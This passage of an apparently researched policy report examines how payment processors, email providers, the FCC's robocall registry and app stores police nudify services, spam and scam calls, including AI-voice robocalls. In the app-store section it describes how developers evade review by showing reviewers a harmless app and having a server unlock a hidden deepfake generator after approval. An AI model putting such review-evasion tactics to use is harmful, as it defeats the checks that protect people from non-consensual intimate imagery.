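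The letter set no deadline and made no threats. South Carolina's attorney general was blunter to the press, warning of "potential legal consequences" in *Attorney General Alan Wilson demands payment platforms stop enabling predators* (2025). Florida did not sign, and a spokesperson for its attorney general told Payments Dive that more needed to be done. Mastercard replied that it had "zero tolerance" for unlawful activity and investigated any it saw or heard about. The other companies did not immediately comment.

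The letter's effect is hard to judge because, although ISD was still finding payment companies' names on nudify sites seven months later, nobody had counted them the same way beforehand. In May 2026 the campaign group UltraViolet (2026) was still urging the attorneys general to follow up their letters with legal action against the two big app store companies. A lawsuit would give payment companies a stronger incentive than a letter, and one may soon test how far their responsibility extends. Lucy (2026) reports in *Payment processors targeted in Florida gambling lawsuit* that five of them are defendants in a Florida casino case that could set a precedent for financial firms.

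### Civitai loses its card processor

Civitai, a lawful company with well-known investors, runs a website where people share AI image models and pay to make pictures with them. Some users shared models that reproduced the faces and bodies of real people, and others used those models to make sexual fakes, as the news site 404 Media repeatedly reported.

In January 2025 payment processors told Civitai to remove all sexual content or lose card payments, according to the company's account (Civitai, 2025). Civitai tightened its policies, but this did not satisfy its processor, which stopped serving it on 22 May, a day earlier than announced (Civitai, *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025*, 2025). The chief executive, Justin Maier, told LA Weekly that he would find a specialist high-risk processor "rather than remove that category". The company expected to resume card payments in June.

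Civitai also banned models of real people in May. It cited new AI laws as part of the reason, and 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* describes the ban as one of several changes made under pressure from payment companies. A similar site, Tensor.Art, temporarily restricted sexual models and models of celebrities because of the same pressure, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Payment companies helped bring about changes in months that years of bad publicity had not, although people who had already downloaded the models could keep using them.

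Civitai did not regain card payments in June. The number of people buying its site currency fell 53%, from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. Some of them may have left because of the ban on content depicting real people rather than the loss of card payments. Either way, the drop was much smaller than the tenfold fall that Savage described, perhaps because many of Civitai's users were determined enough to pay with gift cards or cryptocurrency.

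In October the company opened a separate site without sexual content, which takes cards through Stripe. The original site kept its sexual content and still could not take cards.

If Civitai's account is right, the processors wanted it to remove harmful pictures, such as sexual fakes of a classmate, as well as pictures that usually have no victim, such as sexual images of invented adults. Civitai also says that banning models of real people did not change their minds.

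### Who decides what is lawful

A seller that loses its payment account may have to close, even if no court has found that it did anything wrong. Objections to this became a political cause in the United States with Operation Choke Point, a Department of Justice investigation that began in 2013. The department issued more than 50 subpoenas to banks and payment processors that it suspected of handling money for fraudulent merchants. At the time, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank regulator, had a published list of merchant types that it associated with high risk, which included payday lenders, gun sellers and pornographers alongside Ponzi schemes.

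Lawful businesses in those trades said banks were closing their accounts out of fear of the government. In 2014 a staff report for the Republican-led House oversight committee accused the department of trying to choke off legal businesses. Defenders of the operation replied that its cases concerned real fraud. Four Oaks Bank in North Carolina, for example, paid $1.2 million to settle claims that it had ignored signs of fraud among a payment processor's clients. The FDIC withdrew its list in 2014, and the department ended the operation in 2017.

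President Trump cited Operation Choke Point in an executive order on "debanking" that he signed on 7 August 2025. He told bank regulators to stop using "reputation risk" as a reason for banks to avoid a customer. He told them to look for firms that had refused people over their political or religious beliefs, or over lawful business that the firm disfavoured for political reasons. The attorneys general wrote to the payment companies 15 days later. A company can meet both demands if a nudify site is breaking the law, but if it cannot tell whether a site is doing so, it risks trouble whichever way it decides.

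In July 2025, a few weeks before the order, the online game store Steam removed many sexual games and its smaller rival itch.io hid all of its adult games from search, after an Australian campaign group objected to games about rape and incest. Lawful games disappeared along with those the group had objected to. itch.io said it had acted to protect its relationship with its payment partners (JikGuard, *Valve pushes back after Mastercard denies quashing adult content on game platforms*). It later restored some of the free games.

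In *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025), Mastercard denied that it had evaluated any game or required any restriction, and said that "we allow all lawful purchases on our network". It said it required merchants only to have controls against unlawful purchases, including purchases of illegal adult content. Visa similarly describes its programme for high-risk merchants as a way to keep illegal activity out of its network.

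Valve, which owns Steam, replied that Mastercard had refused to talk to it directly and had spoken to the payment processors and their banks instead. Valve told the processors that its policy was to sell games that were legal to distribute. According to GamingOnLinux's *Mastercard release a statement about game stores, payment processors and adult content* (2025), the processors rejected that, citing Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7 and the risk to the Mastercard brand. The rule lets Mastercard prohibit any sale that, in its sole judgement, could damage its reputation. This gives it much more discretion than a promise to allow every lawful purchase suggests.

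Both accounts can be true, because each company in the chain has a reason to be stricter than the one above it. A cautious processor can want a particular game removed even if Mastercard never mentioned it. Suppose a processor charges 3% to a seller with $100,000 of sales a year, earning $3,000, and would have to pay a $25,000 fine itself. It should expect to lose money on the seller once the chance of a fine passes 12% a year, even though the seller is still probably within the rules. A specialist that charges 10% can accept a chance of up to 40%.

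Some critics accept that payment companies should refuse certain customers. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* objects to their power over lawful art but notes that people had used models on Civitai to harm others. In the counterfeit campaign, the complainant had to show that a particular sale broke a particular rule, and the bank could contest the complaint. The game developers had neither protection. A complaint against a nudify site could meet the same standard with a test purchase and a law that makes the sale illegal where the customer lives. An EU-wide ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 provides such a law.

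## Email and telephone networks

Spammers and scam callers have to use other companies' networks to reach anyone. An email provider such as Google can discard a message before the user sees it, and a phone company can refuse to connect a call. American lawmakers first targeted the senders of spam email.

### What the CAN-SPAM Act achieved

The US CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 lets a business email strangers without asking them first, but the sender must not disguise who it is or write a misleading subject line. The sender must also give a postal address and stop within ten business days when someone opts out. The FTC, state attorneys general and internet providers can sue senders who break these rules, but the people who receive the spam cannot.

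Ordinary businesses mostly complied with the Act. In 2005 FTC staff opted out of emails from about 100 large online retailers, and 89% of the retailers stopped sending them. The FTC can also collect penalties from ordinary businesses that break the Act. In 2024 Verkada, which sells security cameras, agreed to pay $2.95 million for sending about 30 million marketing emails, or about ten cents per email. That was the FTC's largest penalty under the Act.

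Professional spammers ignored the law. Surveys in its first few years found that well under a fifth of spam complied with it. In 2009 Facebook won a $711 million judgment against one of the best-known spammers, Sanford Wallace, who had already filed for bankruptcy. In 2016 he went to prison for two and a half years. Congress had asked the FTC to consider a "do not email" list like the one for telemarketing calls. The FTC advised against it in 2004 because spammers would have used it as a list of working addresses.

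Spam rose from roughly two thirds of all email in 2004 to nearly 90% in 2010, according to the security company Symantec, and did not drop below half until 2015. During those years, police and companies shut down large networks of hijacked computers that sent spam, and brand owners targeted the bank accounts of sellers who advertised through it. Nobody has a good estimate of how much the Act contributed to the decline, but it can't have been much.

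### Filters and proof of the sender

Mailbox companies had a more direct remedy, since they could refuse the mail. A filter scores each message on its content, the record of the server that sent it, and what other users did with similar messages. Google says, plausibly, that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, or nearly 15 billion messages a day. Spammers still send a great deal, and the security company Kaspersky counted 47% of the world's email as spam in 2024.

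Spammers earn so little from each message that a small improvement in filtering can make a campaign unprofitable. For *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues took over part of a spam network and redirected its pharmacy adverts to a harmless copy of the shop. Nearly 350 million emails over 26 days led to 28 attempted purchases, worth about $2,700. Mail servers had accepted fewer than a quarter of the messages, and filters hid many of those from the recipients.

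Filters work better when they know who sent a message. Email originally let anybody type any address in the "from" line, so a criminal could write as a bank. Three standards fix most of this:

- SPF lets the owner of a domain publish a list of the servers that may send its mail.
- DKIM adds a cryptographic signature to each message, which the receiving company checks against a key that the domain's owner has published.
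- DMARC checks that the domain that passed one of these tests matches the one in the "from" line, and tells the receiver what the owner wants done with mail that fails.

A spammer can register a domain for a few dollars and pass all three tests, and some of the earliest users of SPF were spammers. But passing the tests links the mail to a domain, so the mailbox company can keep a record of what that domain sends. The company blocks domains with bad records, and a new domain has no good record to rely on.

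### The rules for bulk senders

In October 2023 Google and Yahoo announced that they would require bulk senders to authenticate their mail from February 2024. Google's rules cover anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. These senders must use all three authentication standards (SPF, DKIM and DMARC), put a one-click unsubscribe link in marketing emails and honor unsubscribe requests within two days. They must also keep their spam rate below 0.3%, which means fewer than 30 spam reports for every 10,000 messages that reach inboxes.

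If the garden centre firm sends its spring newsletter to 6,000 Gmail users, Google treats it as a bulk sender. The firm probably won't have to do much, because the company that sends its newsletters can set up the authentication and add the unsubscribe link. The CAN-SPAM Act gives the firm ten business days to remove someone from the list, while Google gives it two days. Google can also enforce its rules without a lawsuit, by rejecting the mail.

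Google reported that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a drop of 265 billion, and that 50% more bulk senders were following good practice. These counts, which outsiders can't check, show that senders adopted the standards but not that people received less spam, since an authenticated message can still be spam.

Google enforced the rules gradually. It first delayed a small share of mail that failed them, then began rejecting some, and in November 2025 it increased both delays and rejections. Microsoft imposed similar requirements on bulk mail to its consumer Outlook addresses in May 2025. A sender that does not comply can therefore no longer reliably reach users of the three largest American mailbox companies.

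That gives three companies a lot of power over lawful mail. In 2022 researchers at North Carolina State University reported on thousands of emails from candidates in the 2020 US elections. Gmail sent a much larger share of Republican than Democratic candidates' mail to the spam folder, while Outlook and Yahoo sent a somewhat larger share of Democrats' mail there. Gmail's gap shrank once a user moved some messages out of spam. The researchers found no evidence that the differences were intentional. The Republican National Committee sued Google, and a federal judge dismissed the case in 2023, partly because American law protects companies that filter in good faith.

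### How an illegal robocall reaches a phone

A robocall is a call that a machine dials, usually to play a recorded or artificial voice. A gang abroad that wants to reach a pensioner in Ohio can rent software that places calls over the internet and can display almost any number as the caller's. It then buys service from a small internet carrier, which may be two people with a rented server.

The small carrier can't reach the pensioner directly, so it pays a larger carrier to carry the call. That carrier may pass it to another, and each one usually chooses the cheapest route. If the call comes from abroad, the first American company to accept it is called the gateway. The last company in the chain is the pensioner's own phone company. Each carrier knows only which company handed it the call and which company it passed the call to.

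A phone company has less information than an email filter because it must decide within seconds whether to block a call, before anyone has spoken. Until 2017, American carriers generally could not block a call unless the customer had asked them to. Many now block or label suspicious calls, but people also protect themselves by not answering. In *Tired of Robocalls?* (Nguyen, 2026), Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, says most people in his state no longer answer calls from unfamiliar numbers. Unanswered calls also hurt lawful callers, such as a hospital calling about an appointment.

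### Signatures, tracing and the registry

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the American phone network, uses three tools against these calls.

Caller-ID signing, known as STIR/SHAKEN, resembles DKIM. Most large carriers have had to use it since June 2021. The carrier where a call starts attaches a digital signature with a grade. An A means the carrier knows the customer and the customer has a right to the displayed number. A B means it knows the customer but can't vouch for the number, and a C means only that it passed the call on. The signature doesn't show whether the call is lawful, and it is lost when a call crosses older equipment that doesn't use internet technology.

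Traceback finds out where a call came from. The Industry Traceback Group, an industry body, starts with a suspicious call, often one made to a decoy number. It asks the phone company that delivered the call which company passed it on, then asks that company the same question, and so on back to the carrier whose customer made the call. Each carrier must answer within 24 hours, so a call that passed through five carriers could take five days to trace, though automated replies can make tracing much faster.

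The third tool is the Robocall Mitigation Database, which the FCC opened in 2021. Every carrier must file its business details, a plan for keeping illegal calls off its network, and a promise to answer traceback requests. Other carriers may accept calls only from companies listed in the database. When the FCC removes a filing, every carrier that takes calls directly from that company has two business days to stop, except for emergency calls. A small carrier cannot sell phone service if no other carrier will accept its calls.

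The FCC has more control over phone networks than any email company has over email. Google can refuse a sender only for its own users. The FCC can remove a provider from its Robocall Mitigation Database without going to court first, and every carrier in the country must then refuse that provider's calls.

The FCC had good reason to want a tool like this, because its fines had not worked. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that the agency had fined robocallers $208 million since 2015 and collected $6,790.

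### The removals

In January 2024 the FCC gave carriers until 26 February to update their filings with fuller plans, and more than 2,000 missed the deadline. The table shows what the FCC did next.

| Date | FCC action |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | Tells 2,411 carriers to correct their filings or explain why they should stay |
| 6 August 2025 | Removes 185 of them, all of which had come up in at least one traceback |
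| 25 August 2025 | Removes 1,203 more |
| 2 September 2026 | Removes 14 that had not fixed their filings |
| 16 October 2026 | Removes Mexico IP Phone |
| 13 November 2026 | Removes eight that had ignored traceback requests |

The 2025 figures come from the FCC (2025) and its later count, and the September figure comes from the FCC (2026). The last two rows come from D'Attaray (2026), *FCC Bans Mexico IP Phone after Robocall Violations*, and Keith (2026), *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests*.

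Between the start of 2025 and July 2026, the FCC removed more than 1,400 filings from its Robocall Mitigation Database, 1,388 of them in two batches in August 2025. Almost all the removals therefore came from one paperwork check, which took 18 months from the missed deadline to the removals. Some of the paperwork was very poor. The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) mentions one carrier that uploaded an unrelated tax document in place of its plan.

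The FCC removed the carriers in the larger August batch for paperwork failures, but *FCC Enforcement Action Removes Over 1,200 Providers from Robocall Mitigation Database* (2025), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that they had also carried suspected illegal calls and that many had not answered traceback requests. The eight removals of November 2026 are more closely tied to the harm, because a carrier that won't say where a call came from is protecting the caller.

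State attorneys general have run their own campaign, Operation Robocall Roundup. In August 2025 they sent warning letters to 37 small carriers, seven of which the FCC had just removed. More than a year later, in late October 2026, the FCC ordered six of the 37 to fix their protections or lose access to the network, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Pushes Federal Government to Improve Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026).

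### Whether the calls fell

The most widely quoted count of American robocalls comes from YouMail, which sells a call-blocking app. YouMail counts attempted calls to its millions of users and uses the result to estimate a national total, according to Enterprise Security Tech. The estimate includes lawful robocalls, such as payment reminders. Comparing each month with the same month a year earlier removes most seasonal effects.

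| Month | Robocalls | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 3.8 billion | Down 18% |
| December 2025 | 4.1 billion | Down 5.7% |
| March 2026 | 4.2 billion | Down 12.5% |
| July 2026 | 4.35 billion | Almost none |

These figures come from YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 3.8 Billion Robocalls in November 2025* (2025), the Telecompetitor articles *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing* and *Robocalls up month-over-month, down year-over-year*, and ConsumerAffairs' *US robocall volume reaches one year high in July* (2026).

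Robocalls had been falling every month since a peak in April 2025, so the removals in August can't have started the decline, which reached a low of about 3.7 billion calls in October. By July 2026 the volume was back to its level in July 2025, the last full month before the removals. At best, the removals made an existing dip deeper or longer. The yearly total hardly changed, from 52.8 billion in 2024 to 52.5 billion in 2025.

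A rise in lawful calls could hide a fall in scam calls, so the type of call matters. YouMail classed 2.13 billion of the July 2026 calls as telemarketing or suspected scams. That was 5.7% more than in June, which gives no sign of a lasting improvement.

Counts from other sources don't show whether the removals reduced unwanted calls. *Utah spam call complaints surge after years of declines* (Gephardt, 2026) reports that complaints to the federal Do Not Call list rose by about 26% in 2025 after years of decline, but most of that year came before the removals. *Despite Crackdown, Robocalls Remain Consistent* (WJR, 2026) reports fewer unwanted calls than five years ago. The 2025 total in *Oregon Pushes Robocall Crackdown After Americans Got 29.6 Billion Scam Calls* (Megaw, 2026) includes texts, so it can't be compared with YouMail's figures.

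This is probably partly because many of the removed carriers handled few calls. A company that ignores its regulator for 18 months may be doing little business. Nobody has published the share of traffic that the 1,388 carried, so it is hard to judge the effect of the removals from their number.

The FCC did better when it chose a target based on its traffic. In July 2022 it ordered carriers to stop accepting calls from eight small carriers linked to one operation that sold car warranties and had made more than five billion calls in three months of 2021. The FCC later said that warranty robocalls had fallen by 99%. But the total number of robocalls has stayed between about 50 and 55 billion a year for the past five years, so other calls took their place. Stopping one scam can still prevent harm when the total doesn't fall, as it did for people who would have bought a worthless warranty in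 2023.

### Returning under new names

An operator that loses its filing can try to get another. One Owl Telecom, which the FCC acted against in 2023, is a clear example. It had the same staff, internet addresses and customers as two companies that had already received cease-and-desist letters, and it kept carrying illegal calls under the new name.

The FCC also suspects that some operators keep "dummy filings" in the database under other company names, ready to use when they lose their first one. It says it is still looking into them. Nudify sites keep spare domains for the same reason.

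One Owl's predecessors, though, had received letters but had not been removed from the database. The FCC says its experience shows a growing risk that removed operators will come back, but it has not published a count of those that have. It could count them, as researchers did for the seized booters, by comparing the 1,388 removed filings with everything filed since.

A new filing costs very little. The FCC has adopted a $100 fee but had not begun to charge it by July 2026. Suppose a carrier takes in $1,000 a day and has a spare filing ready. If it needs two days to move its customers, it loses about $2,000, much less than the $14,500 that losing a payment account might cost an AI service with the same revenue. Removal is expensive only for a carrier that did not expect it and has no spare, because it has to get a new filing accepted and find another carrier willing to take its calls, which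 might take weeks.

Some carriers have come back openly. In March 2026 the FCC provisionally reinstated 35 carriers and told them to fix their filings. The 14 it removed in September appear to be among the 35.

### What the registry lacks

The biggest gap is that carriers' filings have gone into the FCC's database without anyone first checking that they are true. In 2024, 47 attorneys general complained that filings contained false contact details and blank plans, according to State AG Report's *Bipartisan AG Coalition Urges the FCC to Close Robocall Loophole*. In November 2026, 49 attorneys general asked the FCC to check every filing before letting the carrier send any calls.

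In July 2026, carriers stated in 6,689 filings that they had fully or partly adopted caller-ID signing, but only 2,143 companies were on the official list of those authorized to sign. Some of the gap may be innocent, because related companies may share credentials. Still, a computer could compare the two lists in a minute to find claims that might be false.

The FCC can refuse to let a removed company refile, but the people behind it can set up a new company. In July 2026 the FCC proposed to hold suspicious filings until its staff review them, and to look for new filings that share an address, phone number or manager with a removed company. It also asked whether to bar the people behind a removed carrier, temporarily or permanently, from owning or running another one.

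The FCC is also considering making each carrier provide a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay if the carrier does not. This would deal with the judgment-proof problem, because the money for a fine would be available before any violation. An operator that wanted to return would also need to persuade a bank to back its new company. The FCC has not chosen an amount and asks whether to exempt carriers that have been in business for three years. The 49 attorneys general support requiring some evidence of solvency.

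The FCC's May 2026 proposals target the companies that accept the calls. American carriers must already take reasonable steps to make sure that the carriers they buy traffic from are not sending large volumes of illegal calls, but the rule does not specify those steps. The proposals would set five minimum duties for all carriers (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). A carrier would have to collect information about each company that sends it calls, verify that information, check that the company follows the FCC's rules, monitor its traffic, and cut it off if it is a likely source of illegal calls. Carriers would also have to block internet calls that arrive without a signature.

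The proposed base penalty for failing in these duties is $2,500 a call, so 10,000 calls would mean $25 million. A large carrier could pay that, unlike a two-person one, so it would have a strong reason to be careful about its customers. The attorneys general also seem to have concluded that large carriers are better targets, because the second phase of their campaign is an investigation of four of the country's largest intermediate carriers. Such carriers are far fewer than small ones and have assets that a court can reach.

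The carrier where a call begins would also have to know more about its customers. In spring 2026, the FCC asked which identity details carriers should collect and verify, and 50 attorneys general supported stronger checks in NAAG's *Reply Comments of Fifty (50) State Attorneys General* (2026).

Carriers can also delete their own filings from the database, which hides them from the public, and the FCC worries that some do this to escape enforcement. The attorneys general want old filings made public so that investigators can track a company when it changes its name.

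Slow enforcement is also a problem. The FCC can give a carrier whose filing has serious faults ten days to respond before removing it, and proposes to cut this to five. Blocking a carrier that sends illegal calls falls under separate rules and takes at least 58 days, even though the harm may be greater.

Faster removal would bring more mistakes. If a small carrier also serves a dentist's surgery, the dentist may have two days to find another phone company, and may not know about the problem until calls fail. The FCC proposes to make removed carriers warn their customers, but a company that ignored the FCC's letters may ignore this duty too. The FCC also recognizes that honest carriers sometimes share an office or have similar names, so automatic matching could block them. All of these were still proposals in November 2026.

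### AI voices

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 bans most calls to mobile phones in an "artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has agreed to them. It also restricts such calls when they are made to home phones. In February 2024 the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial, so someone who receives an illegal AI call can sue the caller for $500, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate. The CAN-SPAM Act does not give people who receive spam a right to sue.

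The ruling followed a call that thousands of people in New Hampshire received on 21 January 2024, two days before the state's presidential primary. A voice that sounded like President Biden's told Democrats to stay at home and save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording with AI software. The calls displayed the phone number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party.

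Tracing worked well here. By 6 February, 16 days after the calls, the state's attorney general had publicly named the Texas company that sent them and Lingo Telecom, the carrier that had put them on the network. Lingo had signed the calls with an A, the highest grade, even though it had not checked that the caller had a right to the number. That August it agreed to pay the FCC $1 million and to verify its customers properly.

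The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for faking the caller ID. New Hampshire also prosecuted him for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025. The carrier, which had a business to protect, settled within seven months and changed how it worked. Carriers that sign calls can't detect a cloned voice, but in this case checking the number would have been enough.

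A week after Kramer's acquittal, the US Supreme Court weakened the FCC's ruling on AI voices. In a case about fax advertising, it held that federal trial judges do not have to follow the FCC's reading of the 1991 law. A defendant can now ask a judge to decide independently whether an AI voice is artificial. Most judges will probably agree with the FCC, since a synthetic voice seems to fit the ordinary meaning of the word.

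Another case shows how little a carrier may know about a customer. In February 2024, callers using an artificial voice claimed to be from the FCC's "Fraud Prevention Team", which does not exist. Some of the people they reached worked for the FCC. A year later, the FCC proposed to fine their carrier, Telnyx, about $4.5 million. It alleged that Telnyx had accepted two customers with false names and addresses who paid in Bitcoin. Telnyx denied breaking the rules.

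Some AI impersonators don't use the phone network. In June 2025 someone used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, and contacted three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress through the messaging app Signal. No phone carrier handled those messages as calls, so there was no signature to check, no filing to remove and nobody required to answer a traceback request within 24 hours.

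## App stores and advertising platforms

Apple and Google run the two stores where most people get their phone apps. They can inspect apps before the public uses them and remove them within hours, and they collect payments made inside them. Both companies ban apps that digitally undress people in photos, but in 2026 investigators kept finding such apps in both stores and adverts for them on Facebook and Instagram.

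### What a reviewer sees

A developer opens an account with the store, uploads the app and describes what it does. Software scans the upload, and people check some of what it flags. Apple's software looks for known malicious patterns, compares the app with others and points reviewers to suspicious changes in updates, according to the company's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026). Google says it runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes and keeps checking them after publication.

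Apple reviewed more than 9.1 million submissions in 2025, or about 25,000 a day, and rejected over 2 million. It closed 193,000 developer accounts over fraud concerns and turned away 138,000 people who tried to open one. Google kept 1.75 million apps out of its store that year and banned more than 80,000 developer accounts, down from 2.36 million apps in 2024 and 333,000 accounts in 2023. These figures count only what the stores caught, and nobody knows how much they missed. Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers* takes the drop in Google's numbers as a sign that fewer bad apps are arriving, but the numbers would also fall if bad apps had become better at getting through.

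App store reviewers see an app as it behaves on the day they open it, but its behavior can change later. Most image models are too large for a phone, so the app sends the user's photo to a server, where the model runs, and displays the result. The developer controls that server and can change what it sends without submitting an update. The stores can't ban all such changes, because a newspaper's app has to load today's articles and a shop's app has to load today's prices.

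An evasive deployer can therefore show reviewers a harmless service and replace it after approval, or use a server to choose which version each user gets. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that WIRED uncovered a network of over 400 apps and websites that posed as language tutors, workout coaches and pet photo editors. When someone opened one of the apps, it contacted a server that determined whether to unlock a hidden deepfake generator. The researchers found no fixed rule for who got it, but one trigger seemed to be arriving from an explicit advert on one of Meta's platforms. A reviewer who opens the app without clicking that advert could test it at length and never see the generator.

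Apple told WIRED that the apps had complied with its rules when it reviewed them, and that the developers had later changed the website from which the apps loaded their content. In 2025, Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps that had changed into something else after approval to commit financial fraud, and rejected 22,000 submissions for hidden or undocumented features. The two categories don't match exactly, but the figures suggest that Apple catches more disguised apps after publication than before.

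Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown found 420 face-swap apps in Apple's and Google's app stores and tested 155 of them, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026). About 70% of those tested would put a face onto a nude image without any technical safeguard, and none openly advertised this use. A reviewer could have found the fault in a few minutes by uploading two test pictures. The stores could fix this part of the problem by testing every image editor that way, but testing before approval would not catch an app whose server allows such images only after approval.

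### The findings of 2026

The Tech Transparency Project, a group that investigates large technology companies, searched the Apple and Google app stores in January for words such as "nudify" and "undress". It tested the apps it found with AI-generated pictures of women who do not exist. Its *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* lists 47 apps at Apple and 55 at Google that would show the woman naked or wearing very little. These were 64 different apps, because 38 were in both stores, but later accounts often give the total as about 100.

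The Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* followed in April and examined how people find these apps. The investigators entered seven search terms in each store and tested the top ten results for each. About 40% of the apps could undress a woman or put her in scanty clothing. Both stores showed paid adverts for such apps among the results and suggested further searches as the investigators typed. Apple's suggestions led to nine more apps and Google's to two.

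In letters of 16 July, San Francisco's city attorney, Chiu, told Apple to remove eight apps and Google to remove five, all marketed mainly as face-swapping tools. He also told both companies to stop processing payments for the developers and to check regularly for replacement apps. He accused the companies of helping to sell deepfake pornography, which California law prohibits, by hosting the apps, processing the payments and keeping a share. He gave them 28 days to explain how they would comply and warned of civil penalties of at least $25,000 per violation if the city had to sue. Apple and Google can pay whatever a court orders, unlike most nudify operators.

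Google removed all five apps and said it had suspended hundreds of others with similar features. Apple acted on seven of the eight apps it was ordered to remove. It removed three, began closing their developers' accounts and told four other developers to fix their apps or have them removed, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple ordered to remove 8 AI nonconsensual undressing apps*.

In October, the Tech Transparency Project asked Apple to comment on a third investigation. Three days later, Apple announced new rules that explicitly prohibit apps that generate "nonconsensual intimate imagery" and tighten the ban on hidden features. Apple said in the announcement, which Tsai (2026) quotes in *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*, that the old rules already prohibited both. Tsai, a software developer, was unimpressed and thinks App Review cannot defend against apps that change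 after approval and can only punish their developers later.

The table lists each finding next to the removals that followed. The last figure for Apple comes from AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026).

| 2026 | What investigators found | What the stores removed |
|---|---|---|
| January, Tech Transparency Project | 47 apps at Apple, 55 at Google | 27 or 28 at Apple, 31 at Google |
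| April, Tech Transparency Project | 18 apps at Apple, 20 at Google | 15 at Apple, 7 at Google |
| July, San Francisco | 8 apps at Apple, 5 at Google | 3 at Apple, 5 at Google |
| October, Tech Transparency Project | 135 apps across the two stores | Some at both |
| November, WIRED | Over 400 apps and websites in one network | 19 at Apple, an unstated number at Google |

Many of the 400 were websites or were in Google's store, so Apple's removal of 19 does not mean that it allowed the other 380 to stay in its store.

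Some developers fixed their apps when told of a fault, as ordinary deployers do. A Polish company whose dress-up app had produced a nude picture released a corrected Android version the same day. A Tokyo developer whose app was built on xAI's Grok told the Tech Transparency Project that he "had no idea it was capable of producing such extreme content". He tightened the settings and raised the age rating. By spring, three apps from the January list that had produced nudes, or would have, no longer did so, though they would still put the woman in a bikini. Other developers were unreachable because the email addresses they had given did not work.

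The bikini pictures are one reason counts of these apps differ. The Tech Transparency Project includes apps that go no further than swimwear, because Google's rules prohibit showing people "minimally clothed". One developer replied that swimwear is not sexual content under any standard definition. Another said Google had investigated its app after the January report and found that it complied with every policy. The distinction between swimwear and sexual content may not matter much to a woman whose colleague makes a picture of her in a bikini without asking, but a store that removed every app capable of making such pictures would have to remove most general image editors.

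### What the download totals count

The apps in the October investigation had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue, according to Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026). The April totals were 483 million downloads and $122 million. The totals rose mainly because in October the investigators added search terms such as "AI photo editor" and "AI video generator", which bring up some of the most popular editing apps in the world.

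The totals come from AppMagic, which estimates downloads and sales for each app as a whole, so they include both people who used a face-swap app to put their own head on a footballer and people who used one to undress a classmate. The $3.9 billion is more than 100 times Lakatos's estimate of nudify websites' annual revenue. Nobody has measured what share of the $3.9 billion people paid for undressing, but it is probably small.

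The download totals are more useful as a measure of how many phones have had an app that would make a fake nude image of a person on request. The 135 apps average about 41 million downloads each. An app of that size usually belongs to a company with a reputation and steady income to lose, so the stores could protect many people quickly by requiring the largest apps to filter out these requests, without removing any apps.

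### Blocked words and available apps

ISD's checks seem at first to contradict the October findings. When ISD searched both stores in March 2026, common terms easily brought up nudify apps. In June the same terms no longer did, and ISD concluded that both stores had acted.

Both stores had acted, but mostly by restricting searches. When the Tech Transparency Project tried 14 search terms in its October investigation, both stores blocked "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake", and Apple also blocked "AI NSFW". The investigators found the 135 apps through the remaining terms, most of which anyone might type for an innocent reason. Blocking the explicit words still does some good, because a boy who types "nudify" out of curiosity may give up when he finds nothing, much as the British adverts about booters seem to have put off newcomers. But it doesn't stop a boy who has heard the name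 of an app from a friend.

For the October investigation, the investigators set up four accounts for a 13-year-old American boy, two with each company, and switched on parental controls for one account in each pair. All four could download dozens of the apps, and the stores showed them adverts for more. The controls made no difference because they depend on age ratings, which the stores base on developers' answers about their own apps. In April, 31 of the apps the investigators found had ratings that made them available to minors. Google's spokesman said then that the International Age Rating Coalition sets the ratings in Google's store.

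Removing an app doesn't disable the copies people already have. Apps that the stores removed during the October investigation kept working on the test phones and could still send photos to the developers' servers. If the companies met Chiu's demand to stop processing the developers' payments, those copies would at least stop earning money through the stores.

### Adverts on Facebook and Instagram

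The maker of a disguised app has to tell customers what it really does, and often does so in an advert. Context, a news site, found four apps that looked harmless in Apple's store while their makers promoted them on Facebook and Instagram as tools for removing women's clothes. The network WIRED reported on worked the same way on a larger scale. Apple's reviewers saw the innocent app, while Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had the explicit advert. Meta publishes its adverts in a searchable library, so Apple and Google could search it for adverts that link to their stores and compare each one with what the developer told the store.

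Outside researchers already use the ad library to count nudify adverts. Indicator found more than 25,000 on Meta's platforms in 2025, including at least 9,156 for 11 tools after 10 September. ISD found over 600 identical adverts aimed at British users between April and July that year. The adverts continued in 2026. Indicator counted 4,431 after 4 December 2025 in *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers*, and noted that some led to services that sought payment but delivered no pictures. It counted 11,336 from February in *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*.

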